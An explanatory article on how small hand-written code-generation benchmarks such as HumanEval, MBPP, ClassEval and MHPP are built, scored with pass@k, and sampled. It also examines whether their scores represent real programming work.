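# Small hand-written benchmarks for code-generating language models: sampling, representativeness and what a test-only set can show

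## What a hand-written code benchmark contains and how it is scored

A code-generating language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and source code to write software from a description in ordinary language. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule, to compare these models. Many of the best-known code benchmarks are small. People wrote a few hundred problems by hand, attached automatic checks to each, and released the set only for testing.

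HumanEval is the best known of these benchmarks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it along with Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT model further trained on public code from GitHub. HumanEval has 164 Python problems, each of which requires writing a single function, a short piece of code that takes an input and returns a result.

### One problem in full

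Every HumanEval problem has the same parts. The signature gives the function's name and its inputs. The description, in English, explains what the function should do, usually with a worked example or two. Then come a reference solution by the problem's author and a handful of unit tests, each of which runs a solution on one input and checks the result. Problem 42 in OpenAI's published dataset is about as easy as they get:

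| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Signature | `def incr_list(l: list):` |
| Description | "Return list with elements incremented by 1." |
| First example in the description | `[1, 2, 3]` becomes `[2, 3, 4]` |
| Second example in the description | `[5, 3, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123]` becomes `[6, 4, 6, 3, 4, 4, 10, 1, 124]` |
| Reference solution | `return [(e + 1) for e in l]` |
| First test | `[]` must give `[]` |
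| Second test | `[3, 2, 1]` must give `[4, 3, 2]` |
| Third test | `[5, 2, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123]` must give `[6, 3, 6, 3, 4, 4, 10, 1, 124]` |

The prompt contains the function's signature and description, including the examples, and the model has to write the rest of the function. The prompt does not include the reference solution or the tests, although here the third test is the second example with one number changed.

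The largest Codex model solved this problem on about 90% of tries. Chen and colleagues also show two harder problems. One asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list, and Codex solved it on 17% of tries. The other supplies a function that scrambles a text by rotating each group of three letters, and asks for a function that unscrambles it. The reference solution is a single line that applies the scrambling twice more, because rotating three letters three times restores their original order. Codex solved this problem on 0.5% of tries.

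Problems have 7.7 tests on average, but the number varies widely. Problem 31, which asks whether a number is prime, has 13. Problem 34 has one, which repeats the example in the problem's description. The text of problem 64 still contains a note to "Add more test cases", so the authors had some idea that too few tests might let wrong programs pass.

### How OpenAI wrote the problems

Chen and colleagues wrote new problems because GitHub, the source of Codex's training data, already held solutions to many existing ones. For example, more than ten public repositories contain solutions to problems from Codeforces, a competition site that supplied part of an earlier benchmark, APPS. The training data came from 54 million public repositories and amounted to 159 gigabytes of Python after filtering. A model that does well on existing problems may be reproducing solutions from its training data.

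Writing by hand reduces that risk, but Chen and colleagues concede that it is "not a guarantee" of novelty. Nobody used a program to copy the problems from an existing source, but people who invent small programming exercises often arrive at familiar ones. HumanEval includes problems on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the nth Fibonacci number, both textbook staples. Problem 59 is to find a number's largest prime factor and uses 13195 as an example, as does the puzzle site Project Euler in its own problem on largest prime factors.

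Chen and colleagues list the skills involved (language comprehension, reasoning, algorithms and simple mathematics) and compare some of the problems to easy questions from software job interviews. They do not name a target population, the larger set of problems to which a score is meant to generalize, or give a rule for choosing these 164 problems. OpenAI's dataset card on the hosting site Hugging Face credits the company's engineers and researchers, but its fields on data collection and annotation are blank.

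In HumanEval's files, the first thirty problems carry the author initials "jt", the next batch has no initials, and by problem 64 the tests follow a different template with stock comments. It looks like several people wrote the problems in batches, each with their own habits, rather than drawing them from a list. A HumanEval score therefore primarily describes performance on these 164 problems, and anyone who wants to extend it to Python functions in general has to justify doing so.

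### Running the code instead of comparing the text

In 2021, researchers usually graded generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution. Some required an exact match. Others used BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the short runs of words two texts share.

Problem 42 shows why comparing a program's text with a reference solution is unreliable. One correct Codex answer, `[i + 1 for i in l]`, behaves identically to the reference solution but uses a different variable name and omits the round brackets. Changing the reference solution's plus sign to a minus alters only one character but makes the program wrong for every list that isn't empty. Any function can be written correctly in a huge number of ways, and a text comparison with one of them can't recognise the rest.

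Chen and colleagues plotted the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect Codex programs for four randomly chosen HumanEval problems. The two distributions overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. A model could therefore improve its BLEU score without writing more programs that work.

HumanEval measures functional correctness. A program counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's unit tests, with no partial credit. Chen and colleagues' main argument for this rule is that programmers judge code the same way, since most organisations test new code before accepting it. Scoring requires running the model's code, which could delete files or contact other machines, so OpenAI built an isolated environment to run it in. A wrong program that passes all the tests is still counted as correct.

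### pass@k

Because a language model's output is partly random, Codex will usually write two different programs if given the same problem twice. Each problem therefore has some probability *p* that a single try succeeds. The standard measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* tries passes all the tests, averaged over the problems. With *k* = 1, it is the average of *p* over the problems.

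The direct way to measure pass@k is to generate *k* programs for each problem and see whether any of them works. That gives noisy results. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number *n* of programs per problem (200 in their experiments, for *k* up to 100), count the number *c* that pass, and compute for each problem

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* programs that contain no correct one.

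Suppose a model writes five programs, two of them pass, and we want to estimate pass@2. Five programs form ten pairs, and three of those pairs contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.70. The shortcut of using the observed success rate, 2/5 = 0.4, gives a lower estimate, 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64, because it allows the same failed program to be drawn twice.

At first sight the shortcut has the better answer. If the model's true success rate is 0.4, its true pass@2 is exactly 0.64! But 0.4 is only an estimate from five programs, and the same model could easily have produced one success, or three. Here is every possible outcome for a model whose true rate is 0.4:

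| Correct programs out of 5 | Chance of this outcome | Formula | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.078 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.259 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.346 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.230 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.077 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 0.640 | 0.592 |

The formula's estimate can be too high or too low in any single case but is right on average, while the shortcut's is too low on average. Chen and colleagues found that this shortfall shrinks as *n* grows but persists even when *n* is more than five times *k*. Two laboratories using the shortcut could therefore publish different scores for the same model only because one of them generated more programs.

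In the general proof, any particular group of *k* programs out of the *n* has a (1 − p)^k chance of failing completely. The fraction in the formula is the proportion of groups that failed completely, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k, and one minus that is the true pass@k.

Pass@k has to be calculated for each problem before averaging over problems. Codex's success rates on the three problems that Chen and colleagues print are 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, so its average pass@1 is 0.36. Its average pass@100 is 0.80, because all 100 attempts at the third problem would fail about 61% of the time. Using the average success rate of 0.36 for every problem would instead give a pass@100 of nearly 1.

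A high pass@100 can also overstate how useful a model is. It counts a problem as solved if any of the 100 programs passes the tests, but a person asking for code normally doesn't have those tests to find the program that works. Chen and colleagues generated 100 programs per problem with Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions. At least one program worked for 77.5% of the problems. When they chose one program per problem without using the tests, by taking the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token (a word or fragment of one), it worked for 44.5%.

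### Training, development and test sets

Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three sets. The model learns from the training set. Researchers use the development set to choose between versions of the model, wordings of the prompt and other settings. They leave the test set untouched until the end, so that the final score comes from problems that influenced none of those choices. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for documenting benchmarks, calls the development set a validation set. APPS has 5,000 training problems and 5,000 test problems. HumanEval has only a test set, of 164 problems, so Chen and colleagues had to build the training material for Codex-S separately, from about 10,000 competition and interview problems and some 40,000 functions traced in open-source projects. Researchers who want to choose a setting for HumanEval must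 likewise find other problems to try it on, or use the test problems and lose the protection of a separate test set.

### Scores in 2021 and now

In 2021 the largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), reached a pass@1 of 28.8%. GPT-3, the general-purpose model OpenAI had developed it from, solved none of the problems, and GPT-J, a freely available model half the size of Codex, solved about 11%. Codex-S reached 37.7%. With 100 tries per problem, the original Codex solved 72.3% according to the paper's results table, or 70.2% according to its abstract.

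Those scores are now out of date. CodeSOTA, a third-party leaderboard, lists pass@1 scores dated March and April 2026 of 97.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, 96.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5. The list probably mixes ways of scoring, so the exact order is not very reliable. CodeSOTA describes its scores as one try per problem, but one try at each of 164 problems can yield 97.0% (159 solved) or 97.6% (160 solved), not 97.3%. Still, the leading models are all within a few problems of the maximum.

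This is usually called saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to its ceiling and their scores can no longer be distinguished statistically, and they name HumanEval as an example. To compute their index, they divide the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models by the gap's standard error, the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. They then use the result, R, to calculate exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top models' scores get closer together.

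For CodeSOTA's top five, the index is about 0.90, and Akhtar and colleagues count anything from 0.7 upward as high. But that figure depends on a debatable choice. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating the comparison, they treat a set of *n* problems as if it had only √n. With all 164 problems counted in full, the index falls to about 0.26. Even then, the models' scores don't count as different, because the gap of 2.5 percentage points is only 1.2 standard errors and Akhtar and colleagues require 1.96.

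Many benchmarks besides HumanEval are saturated. Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined, though those with larger test sets tended to be less saturated. They add that saturation can be a good sign if the benchmark was valid and the models have really mastered the task.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, reports that benchmarks built around whole software projects and autonomous agents, such as Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, now dominate the announcements of new models. Comparisons that still use short, self-contained problems tend to use harder and newer ones. In *OpenCompass* (2026), which describes an evaluation platform of the same name, the only code benchmark in the results table is LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems. The listed models score between 65% and 86% on it.

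The replacement benchmarks also become less useful over time. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source projects, had a top score of 97% by September 2026, according to Kadam. OpenAI had already stopped using it in February, and explained in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that every leading model the company tested had seen some of the problems or solutions in training.

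HumanEval is now used mainly in research on code-generation techniques, where it is convenient because it is small, takes little compute to run and has years of earlier results. Kadam's experiments use HumanEval+, a version with more tests per problem, even though Kadam considers it "likely contaminated" and close to its ceiling for the strongest models.

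## How the problems are written and selected

OpenAI published little about how its staff chose HumanEval's 164 problems, but the makers of other code benchmarks have described their procedures in more detail. Their decisions about scope, writers, tests and checking all affect which kinds of problem are likely to end up in the set.

Four benchmarks obtained their problems in different ways. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of short exercises collected from crowdworkers. *ClassEval* (Du, Liu et al., 2023) contains much longer tasks written by a small group of programmers. For *MHPP*, Dai, Lu and colleagues (2024) first listed the things that are hard for models, then had people write problems for each. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar et al., 2022) translates HumanEval and MBPP into 18 more programming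 languages and adds no new problems.

| | MBPP | ClassEval | MHPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 974 | 100 | 210 |
| Writers | Crowdworkers with basic Python | Nine programmers, most with two to four years of Python | Twelve people with a master's degree or doctorate in computer science |
| Average lines in a reference solution | 6.8 | 45.7 | 14.9 |
| Average tests per problem | 3.0 | 33.1 | 14.0 |

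### Deciding what to leave out

A benchmark's scope rules out some problems before anyone writes them. Du and colleagues wanted to test whether models can write classes, which are groups of functions that share data. One of their tasks is to write a class for a vending machine, with functions for inserting coins, buying an item and restocking. The function for buying an item has to check the balance and reduce the stock, so the functions have to work together.

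ClassEval uses classes as its problems because over 70% of the functions in open-source projects depend on other code in the project, whereas 157 of HumanEval's 164 problems stand alone. It deliberately avoids classes whose functions don't interact, and 314 of its 412 functions (76%) use the class's shared data or call another function in the same class.

Du and colleagues also excluded five areas of programming from ClassEval: networks, graphical interfaces, data visualisation, system programming and concurrent programming, in which several processes run at once. Excluding them is practical because such programs often need other classes or a particular environment, and a simple unit test can't easily check them. But these areas make up a good deal of professional programming, and a ClassEval score doesn't measure a model's ability in any of them.

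The authors took task ideas from existing benchmarks, the Python Package Index (a public library of Python software) and their own brainstorming. They produced 27 tasks on management systems, such as student registration and film booking, 26 on data formatting, 16 on mathematics, and smaller numbers on games, file tools, database operations and text processing. These numbers depend on what the authors happened to look at and think of, so they don't show how common each kind of program is.

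### Who writes the problems

Crowdworkers from a pool at Google wrote the MBPP problems. For each problem, they wrote a short description, a function that solved it and three tests. The description had to be concrete enough for a person to write the code without asking questions. The function had to run by itself and print nothing. The crowdworkers could look things up on the internet.

These instructions favour short, familiar exercises. Someone with basic Python who looks online for ideas will probably write something close to a textbook problem. The descriptions are mostly one sentence long, and the median solution has five lines. Austin and colleagues labelled a random sample of 100 problems, giving some more than one label, and found that 58 were mathematical, 43 involved lists, 19 involved text and 9 involved integer sequences. Only two centred on any other data structure.

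ClassEval's problems took far longer to write. Du and colleagues put the work at about 500 person-hours, or five hours per task, and the conference version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Class Level Code Generation*, gives the same figure. They stopped at 100 tasks because of the effort required. At that rate, a set as large as MBPP would take nearly 4,900 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person. The successor, *ClassEval-Pro* (2026), instead uses a pipeline that its makers designed to produce harder tasks.

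### Solutions and tests

Someone also has to write tests for every problem, which favours problems with one definite answer that a program can check quickly. Under ClassEval's strict rules, functions take only simple inputs such as numbers and text, and return a value wherever possible. Writers must avoid actions that are hard to test, such as closing a database connection. Each function needs at least five tests, each class needs further tests that call its functions in sequence, and no test may run for more than five seconds. These rules would probably exclude a task such as making a web page easier to read.

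Gaps in a problem's description are harder to notice when the same person writes the description and the solution. In MBPP, the same crowdworker wrote each problem's description, solution and tests. If the description leaves something out, the solution will still pass, because the writer knows what the description was supposed to mean. ClassEval's solutions came from four programmers who had not written the descriptions or tests, so a gap in a description was more likely to cause a failed test, which somebody could then investigate.

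MBPP partly makes up for vague descriptions by including all three tests in the prompt. The tests show the function's name, the order of its inputs and three correct answers. Cassano and colleagues considered hidden tests a much better way to evaluate code, so they removed the tests from the prompts in their version. They then had to add the function's name and inputs, which a model would otherwise have to guess.

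### Review and repair

Austin and colleagues found several kinds of fault in MBPP. Some descriptions were ambiguous, such as "Write a python function to count the number of squares in a rectangle." Some functions had odd inputs, such as a list and its length as separate arguments. Austin and colleagues checked part of the set by hand, editing some problems and discarding others, which left 426 checked problems.

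To see what difference this made, they compared the original and edited versions of 100 problems. The edits had changed the description or the tests in 71 of them. Their largest model, with 137 billion parameters, solved 63 of the originals and 79 of the edited versions. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 80 tries passed. About two of the sixteen extra problems had no edits, so chance explains a little of the rise. The model was the same for both versions, and most of the rise came from better problems.

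Austin and colleagues then examined the problems on which the two versions gave different results. In 15 cases only the description had changed, and 11 of those edits added missing detail. Review therefore makes a set better at measuring whether a model can write code from clear instructions. It also removes the vague requests that people often make in practice, so the score is a weaker measure of how a model handles them.

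Unlike HumanEval, MBPP has a training set, though it is unusual in being smaller than the test set. Austin and colleagues set aside 500 problems for testing, 374 for further training, 90 for validation and 10 as prompt examples. *Dr. Boot* (2025), a study of models that repair their own programs, reports that researchers usually train on the much larger APPS and keep MBPP for testing, probably because MBPP is small and its problems are simpler.

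### Writing to a list of weaknesses

Dai and colleagues audited MBPP and HumanEval before they wrote MHPP (Mostly Hard Python Problems). They traced 18.82% of the errors that strong models such as GPT-4 made on MBPP to the problems themselves: 10.59% to unclear descriptions and 8.23% to missing constraints or wrong tests. These percentages are consistent with 16 errors out of 85, so the true share could easily be several points higher or lower. They found that 77% of the problems were about mathematics or lists.

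Dai and colleagues found that 65.4% of MBPP's test problems appeared to be online already. They used a program that searches the web for each problem's description and flags any match with a similarity above 0.7. They suggest that the cause may be Google's decision to let crowdworkers use the internet without filtering out copied questions.

Austin and colleagues had found much less overlap when they compared MBPP's reference solutions, line by line, with their own model's training data. Only 32 of the 974 solutions had more than half of their lines in any one document. The two results are compatible, because a description can be on the web while its solution is missing from a particular model's training data. A match also doesn't prove that a crowdworker copied anything, because the descriptions average only about 16 words and people often invent the same small exercises independently. MBPP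 has been public since 2021, so a later search might also find copies of it.

For HumanEval, Dai and colleagues looked at the mistakes of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek Coder and sorted their causes into seven "challenges". Twelve writers then produced 30 new problems for each. The last column gives the pass@1 of GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested in 2024:

| Challenge | What each problem had to contain | GPT-4o |
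|---|---|---|
| Distraction | More than 200 words, with irrelevant information | 52.9% |
| Redefinition | More than one invented concept or rule | 60.1% |
| Shortcut | A short solution through mathematics, game theory or lateral thinking | 36.3% |
| Commonsense | More than one everyday concept, left unexplained | 58.8% |
| Corner case | More than one special case to handle | 45.4% |
| Complexity | More than three steps | 46.1% |
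| Code sense | More than one specific Python package | 58.2% |

This procedure guarantees that rare kinds of problem are included, but it also fixes their weight in the score. GPT-4o's overall score of 51.1% is the plain average of the seven rows. If half the problems had been shortcuts and the rest split equally among the other six challenges, it would have scored about 45%, and with no shortcuts, about 54%. Programmers presumably don't meet the seven challenges equally often, so the overall score depends heavily on the decision to write 30 problems for each.

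The list also leaves out easy problems. Dai and colleagues classed 17.7% of HumanEval problems as basic, meaning they need only elementary skills, and MHPP has no such category. GPT-4o's scores of 91.0% on HumanEval and 51.1% on MHPP are therefore both reasonable for the problems in each set.

MHPP started from the mistakes that models made on HumanEval, so it could have had the same gaps as that benchmark. To avoid this, Dai and colleagues had the writers go beyond what HumanEval covers. For example, HumanEval's commonsense problems involve simple things such as the alphabet or cars, and MHPP adds physics and chemistry.

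MHPP's writers were not allowed to copy or reword existing problems. Reviewers searched the internet for each problem, and the team replaced six that a search program had flagged. These rules and checks make it harder for a model to succeed from memory, but they also remove ordinary problems, since common programming tasks are the most likely to be online. To keep the problems from leaking later, Dai and colleagues don't publish the full set. Researchers submit their models' answers and get back a report.

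### Translating an existing set

Cassano and colleagues avoided most of the work of writing problems by translating existing ones from Python. For each of 18 languages, they built a small program, typically about 200 lines long, that converts a problem's function signature, description and tests. The program doesn't need to convert the solution, because the model being tested generates it.

Cassano and colleagues dropped three of HumanEval's 164 problems when translating the benchmark into other programming languages, because those prompts include an extra Python function. Up to five more problems can't be translated into certain languages that require the programmer to declare the exact type of data a function takes. The translation method also requires inputs and outputs to be plain data, such as numbers, text and lists. Cassano and colleagues left out C and SQL because they lack close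 equivalents for some of Python's data types.

The remaining 161 problems in 19 languages, including Python, make up to 3,059 entries but only 161 different tasks. A model that can't produce a method for finding a prime factor will probably fail in Python, Perl and Rust. In the extreme case where every problem gave the same result in every language, the 3,059 results would contain no more information than 161.

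The same caution applies to their own comparison of HumanEval and MBPP. Across three models and 19 languages, models scored higher on MBPP in 51 of 57 comparisons. This is good evidence that MBPP is easier for those models, but the comparisons aren't independent, because they all use translations of the same two sets of problems.

Translation shows how well a model handles different languages, which was the purpose, but it can't add kinds of task that the original lacks. People often use Bash to manage files and start other programs, for example, but the Bash version of HumanEval still consists of exercises about numbers, text and lists written for Python. Mistakes in the original also carry over. The Perl translation of one HumanEval description repeats a typo, "is" instead of "if".

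### Keeping the problems that models fail

A benchmark's makers can also run models on a pool of existing problems and keep only the hard ones. Aider (2024), an open-source project that develops a programming assistant, did this for its polyglot benchmark. The problems cover six languages and come from Exercism, a website that teaches programming through exercises. According to LLM Stats' *Aider-Polyglot Edit*, the benchmark consists of 225 problems that at most three of seven leading models had solved. Aider wanted top models to score between 5% and 50%. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* explains that a model gets two attempts at each problem, and that the second prompt includes the errors from the first attempt.

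A model that scores 40% can probably solve far more than 40% of Exercism's exercises, because the filter removed most of the easy ones. The filter also limits the average score of the seven models that took part. If at most three of them solved each remaining problem, their average on those problems can't exceed 3/7, or 43%.

Part of that low average is bad luck. Suppose seven models are equally good, and each has an independent 50% chance of solving any problem. The filter keeps half the problems. Of every 64 it keeps, on average 1 was solved by none of the models, 7 by one, 21 by two and 35 by three. That averages 2.4 successes out of 7, so the seven models score 34% on the remaining problems. An eighth model of the same ability, whose results the filter didn't use, would score 50% on them on average.

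In this example, the seven models would score 50% again if they were rerun. In practice, models also consistently fail on some kinds of problems, and the filter selects for those too. A newer model with different weaknesses can therefore score higher than the original seven even if it is no better overall.

Keeping only the problems that models fail also raises the share of faulty ones. If 20 problems in a pool of 1,000 have wrong tests that reject every correct solution, the models will fail all 20, so the filter will keep them. If it keeps 250 problems, the share of faulty ones rises from 2% to 8%. Benchmark makers who select problems this way therefore have more reason than most to check the ones they keep.

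The room for improvement shrank quickly. Willison's *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet* reported a top score of 64.9% by February 2025, and Steel.dev later listed GPT-5 at 88.0%. The problems were hard for the leading models of late 2024, but not necessarily hard in general.

### How many makers check their problems

In *How Should We Build A Benchmark?*, Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied how carefully people build code benchmarks. They used earlier research and interviews with people who build models and benchmarks to write How2Bench, a checklist of 55 criteria covering a benchmark's design, construction, evaluation, analysis and release. They then applied the checklist to 274 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2024, examined 30 of them more closely and surveyed 49 researchers.

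In a survey of 274 code benchmarks, nearly 70% had no data quality assurance. Manual checking was the most common kind, at 22.6%, while only 2.2% relied on running the code. About 62% either didn't remove duplicates or didn't mention doing so. The survey covers all kinds of code benchmark, including many assembled automatically from public code, so the shares for hand-written sets may differ. It also relies largely on what the makers published, and some may have made checks they never described.

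In the newest version, from February 2026, 48.1% of the 572 benchmarks covered had no quality assurance. One of its summary boxes gives the share with a check as only 31%, which contradicts this and may be left over from the earlier version. The number of benchmarks with manual checks rose from 60 in 2024 to 159 in 2025, while the number of openly released benchmarks rose more slowly, from 136 to 235. Checking therefore seems to have become more common, although some of the increase reflects growth in the field.

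Tests have improved less. In the 2026 version, 84.2% of benchmarks were built without considering test coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. Cao and colleagues found that researchers often knew about good practices but skipped them for lack of time, which is understandable given that each ClassEval task took five hours. Mistakes can also spread, because over 18% of the benchmarks in the original survey had supplied data for later ones.

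## The larger set of problems and why it is rarely sampled at random

None of the benchmarks described so far was randomly sampled from a list of programming problems, so their scores are weak evidence of how a model would do on other problems. Survey statisticians have terms for this difficulty that apply to code benchmarks with little change.

### Populations, frames and samples

*Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021), a set of recommendations for building machine-learning datasets, treats the target population, the larger set that a score is meant to describe, as every observation that could occur where the system will operate. For a coding model, this population depends on who is using it, because a bank's programmers and a first-year student need very different programs.

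A sampling frame is the actual list from which a researcher draws a sample. It rarely matches the target population exactly. A telephone directory leaves out people with unlisted numbers, and a list of GitHub projects leaves out code that companies keep private.

A problem's selection probability is its chance of ending up in the sample. If someone draws 200 problems at random from a list of 10,000, each has a 2% chance. Samples differ mainly in whether anyone knows these chances:

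| Type of sample | How someone picks the problems | Selection probability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | By lot, from the whole frame | Known and equal | 200 functions drawn from a list of all the functions in a company's software |
| Stratified random | By lot, within groups (strata) of the frame | Known, but can differ between groups | 50 functions drawn from each of the company's four departments |
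| Purposive | By judgement, to meet stated aims | Unknown | MHPP's 30 problems for each of seven challenges |
| Convenience | By taking what is easy to get | Unknown | Questions from an exam that is already online |

Researchers can correct for a deliberate imbalance in a sample if they know each item's probability of being selected. Suppose a company's software has 10,000 functions, of which 200 deal with security. A tester draws 100 security functions and 100 others, and a model writes 30 of the security functions and 90 of the others correctly. The unweighted average is 60%. But each security function in the sample represents two in the software, while each of the others represents 98. Weighting each group by its share of the software gives a score of 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 90% = 88.8%.

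Nobody can make this correction for MHPP, because nobody knows how often its seven challenges come up in practice.

### Three candidate populations

The broadest candidate for the larger set is every self-contained Python problem. No complete list of these could exist, because there is no limit to how many can be written. HumanEval's problem 42, for example, asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, and other problems could ask for a function that adds 2, 3 or any other number.

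The problems in an infinite set also can't all have the same chance of selection. If that chance were zero, no problem would ever be selected, and if it were above zero, the chances would add up to more than 1. Someone would have to make some problems likelier than others, perhaps by favouring short or useful ones. Random sampling was supposed to avoid such judgements about which problems matter. Generating Python text at random wouldn't help either, because nearly all of it would be gibberish and most of the rest would be programs that nobody wants.

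The set of all functions in public repositories is a more manageable population. OpenAI collected 54 million repositories to train Codex, so a long but incomplete list is feasible. Anyone compiling it would need a rule for copies, since the same function can appear in thousands of projects. They would also have to choose between drawing functions directly, which favours large projects, and drawing projects first, which gives a hobby project the same chance of being picked as a major library.

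A draw from this list would look very different from HumanEval. *EvoCodeBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites figures for 500 real projects with more than a million functions, of which only 27% are standalone. At that rate, a random draw of 164 functions would contain about 44 standalone ones, while HumanEval has 157 by Du and colleagues' count. The rest of the draw would depend on other code in the project, which the model would also need to see.

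The draw would also yield functions, which are not yet problems. Some would be empty or only set starting values. Many would probably lack tests, or a description clear enough for another programmer to work from, and somebody would have to write these before the function could go into a benchmark.

The third candidate, every request that users send to a coding assistant, is probably closest to what most people want a score to measure. The company that runs the assistant may have a list of these requests in its logs, but outsiders don't. A random draw would presumably include vague requests, follow-ups such as "now make it faster", questions about private files and tasks with no single right answer. Few would come with tests, and publishing the requests could expose users' private code. The population also changes, because people ask for different things once an assistant can do more.

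### What benchmark makers write about their samples

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that anyone who releases a dataset should publish answers to a standard set of questions about it. The questions cover why the dataset exists, what it contains, how its makers collected and processed the data, and how they will distribute and maintain it. Gebru and colleagues don't intend the questions as a checklist, and they advise dataset makers to read them all before collecting data, while they can still change their plans.

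One question is whether the dataset contains every possible entry or is a sample from a larger set. If it is a sample, its makers should name the larger set, state whether the sample is representative, and explain either how they verified that it is or why it isn't. A later question is what sampling strategy they used, such as a fixed rule or a random draw with specific probabilities.

These questions follow older advice from the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) explains that they accepted the term "representative sample" only if the writer also said how the sample was obtained.

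Several makers of code benchmarks have filled in datasheets, but their answers to the sampling questions often don't address what was asked. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) answered the question about a larger set by saying that APPS has "a subset of all possible test cases for its problems". This is true but doesn't identify the larger set from which the 10,000 problems were sampled. Under sampling strategy, they wrote that they left out problems that needed images, lacked solutions and tests, or were duplicates.

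APPS could have described its larger set of problems much better, because its problems came from coding websites such as Codeforces and Kattis, whose problems are easy to list. Hendrycks and colleagues mention, while discussing copyright, that they took only a fraction of each site's problems, but they don't explain how they chose them. They also introduce their datasheet as one for "the ETHICS dataset", an unrelated dataset, so they may have adapted it from an earlier form.

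Even the APPS test set is not a random half of APPS. Hendrycks and colleagues fixed the number of test problems at each difficulty level and favoured problems with more unit tests. Introductory problems make up 36% of APPS but only 20% of the test set. GPT-Neo, the best model they tested in 2021, fully solved 3.9% of the introductory test problems, 0.57% of the interview-level ones and none at competition level, for an average of 1.12%. The average would have been about 1.7% if the levels had been weighted as in the full collection.

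The datasheet for MultiPL-E, the translated version of HumanEval and MBPP, describes the sets as cleaned versions of the originals, with three HumanEval problems left out. This treats HumanEval as the larger set, so it can't help a reader who wants to know what HumanEval itself represents.

Long Code Arena, a group of six benchmarks built from whole software projects, is clearer about where its problems come from. The datasheet for its 150 library-based problems describes them as a sample from a larger set of Python repositories and lists the filters. A project needed at least 1,000 commits (saved changes), ten contributors and a folder of usage examples, and 883 projects qualified. Each example then had to contain at least 400 characters of comments and use at least ten functions or other elements specific to its library. This left 150 examples from 62 libraries.

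The benchmark's 150 problems are all the examples from the collected projects that met these rules, so there was no random sampling. They form a well-defined but narrow population, and the filters favour large, well-documented libraries.

A poor answer about sampling in a datasheet doesn't always mean the problems were poorly sampled. Li and colleagues wrote "N/A" under sampling strategy in EvoCodeBench's datasheet, but their paper describes choosing functions at random from a filtered list.

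### CodeEval

Brahman and Mahoor (2026) call their benchmark, *CodeEval*, representative, although they did not draw a sample. They wrote its 602 Python problems themselves between November 2023 and July 2025. The problems comprise 374 functions and 228 classes, and cover 24 categories, such as error handling, sorting and concurrency, at three levels of difficulty. Like HumanEval, the set is for testing only.

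In their datasheet, Brahman and Mahoor point out that nobody could capture every problem that can be written in self-contained Python. They add that their own problems are "diversified enough to be a good representative of a benchmark dataset" for testing how well models understand Python. They answer the question about sampling strategy with "N/A".

"N/A" is reasonable for problems that the authors made up, because they had no list to sample from. But then only the variety of the problems supports the claim that the set is representative, and a varied set can still have the wrong proportions. CodeEval has 48 problems on operator overloading (redefining symbols such as "+" for new kinds of object) and only 20 on error handling, although most Python programmers probably handle errors far more often than they overload operators.

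These proportions can change which model comes out ahead. CodeEval gives partial credit, so its scores are average shares of tests passed:

| | Functions | Classes | CodeEval's mix (62% functions) | If 90% were functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 90.1% | 87.1% | 88.9% | 89.8% |
| o4-mini | 91.6% | 82.2% | 88.0% | 90.7% |

Qwen3-235B leads on CodeEval's current mix of functions and classes, but o4-mini would lead if more than about 77% of the problems were functions. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but even if the scores were exact, the ranking would depend on how many functions and classes Brahman and Mahoor chose to write.

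The paper's statistical validation concerns the difficulty levels. Brahman and Mahoor assigned each problem to a level according to the Python concepts it needs, then checked whether 15 models did worse at higher levels. The drop from the intermediate to the advanced level was large and statistically significant (p < 0.001). The difference between the beginner and intermediate levels was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.067).

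In Brahman and Mahoor's results, four of the 15 models scored higher on intermediate problems than on beginner ones, which contradicts their statement that all the models got worse as the problems became more complex. GPT-4.1, the best model overall, rose from 93.8% to 94.7%.

To test whether the set is representative, Brahman and Mahoor would have needed outside information about the population, such as how often each of their 24 categories comes up in real Python code. Better evidence for the difficulty levels wouldn't show that the set is representative, because someone could write 600 problems about chess, sort them perfectly by difficulty and pass the same check.

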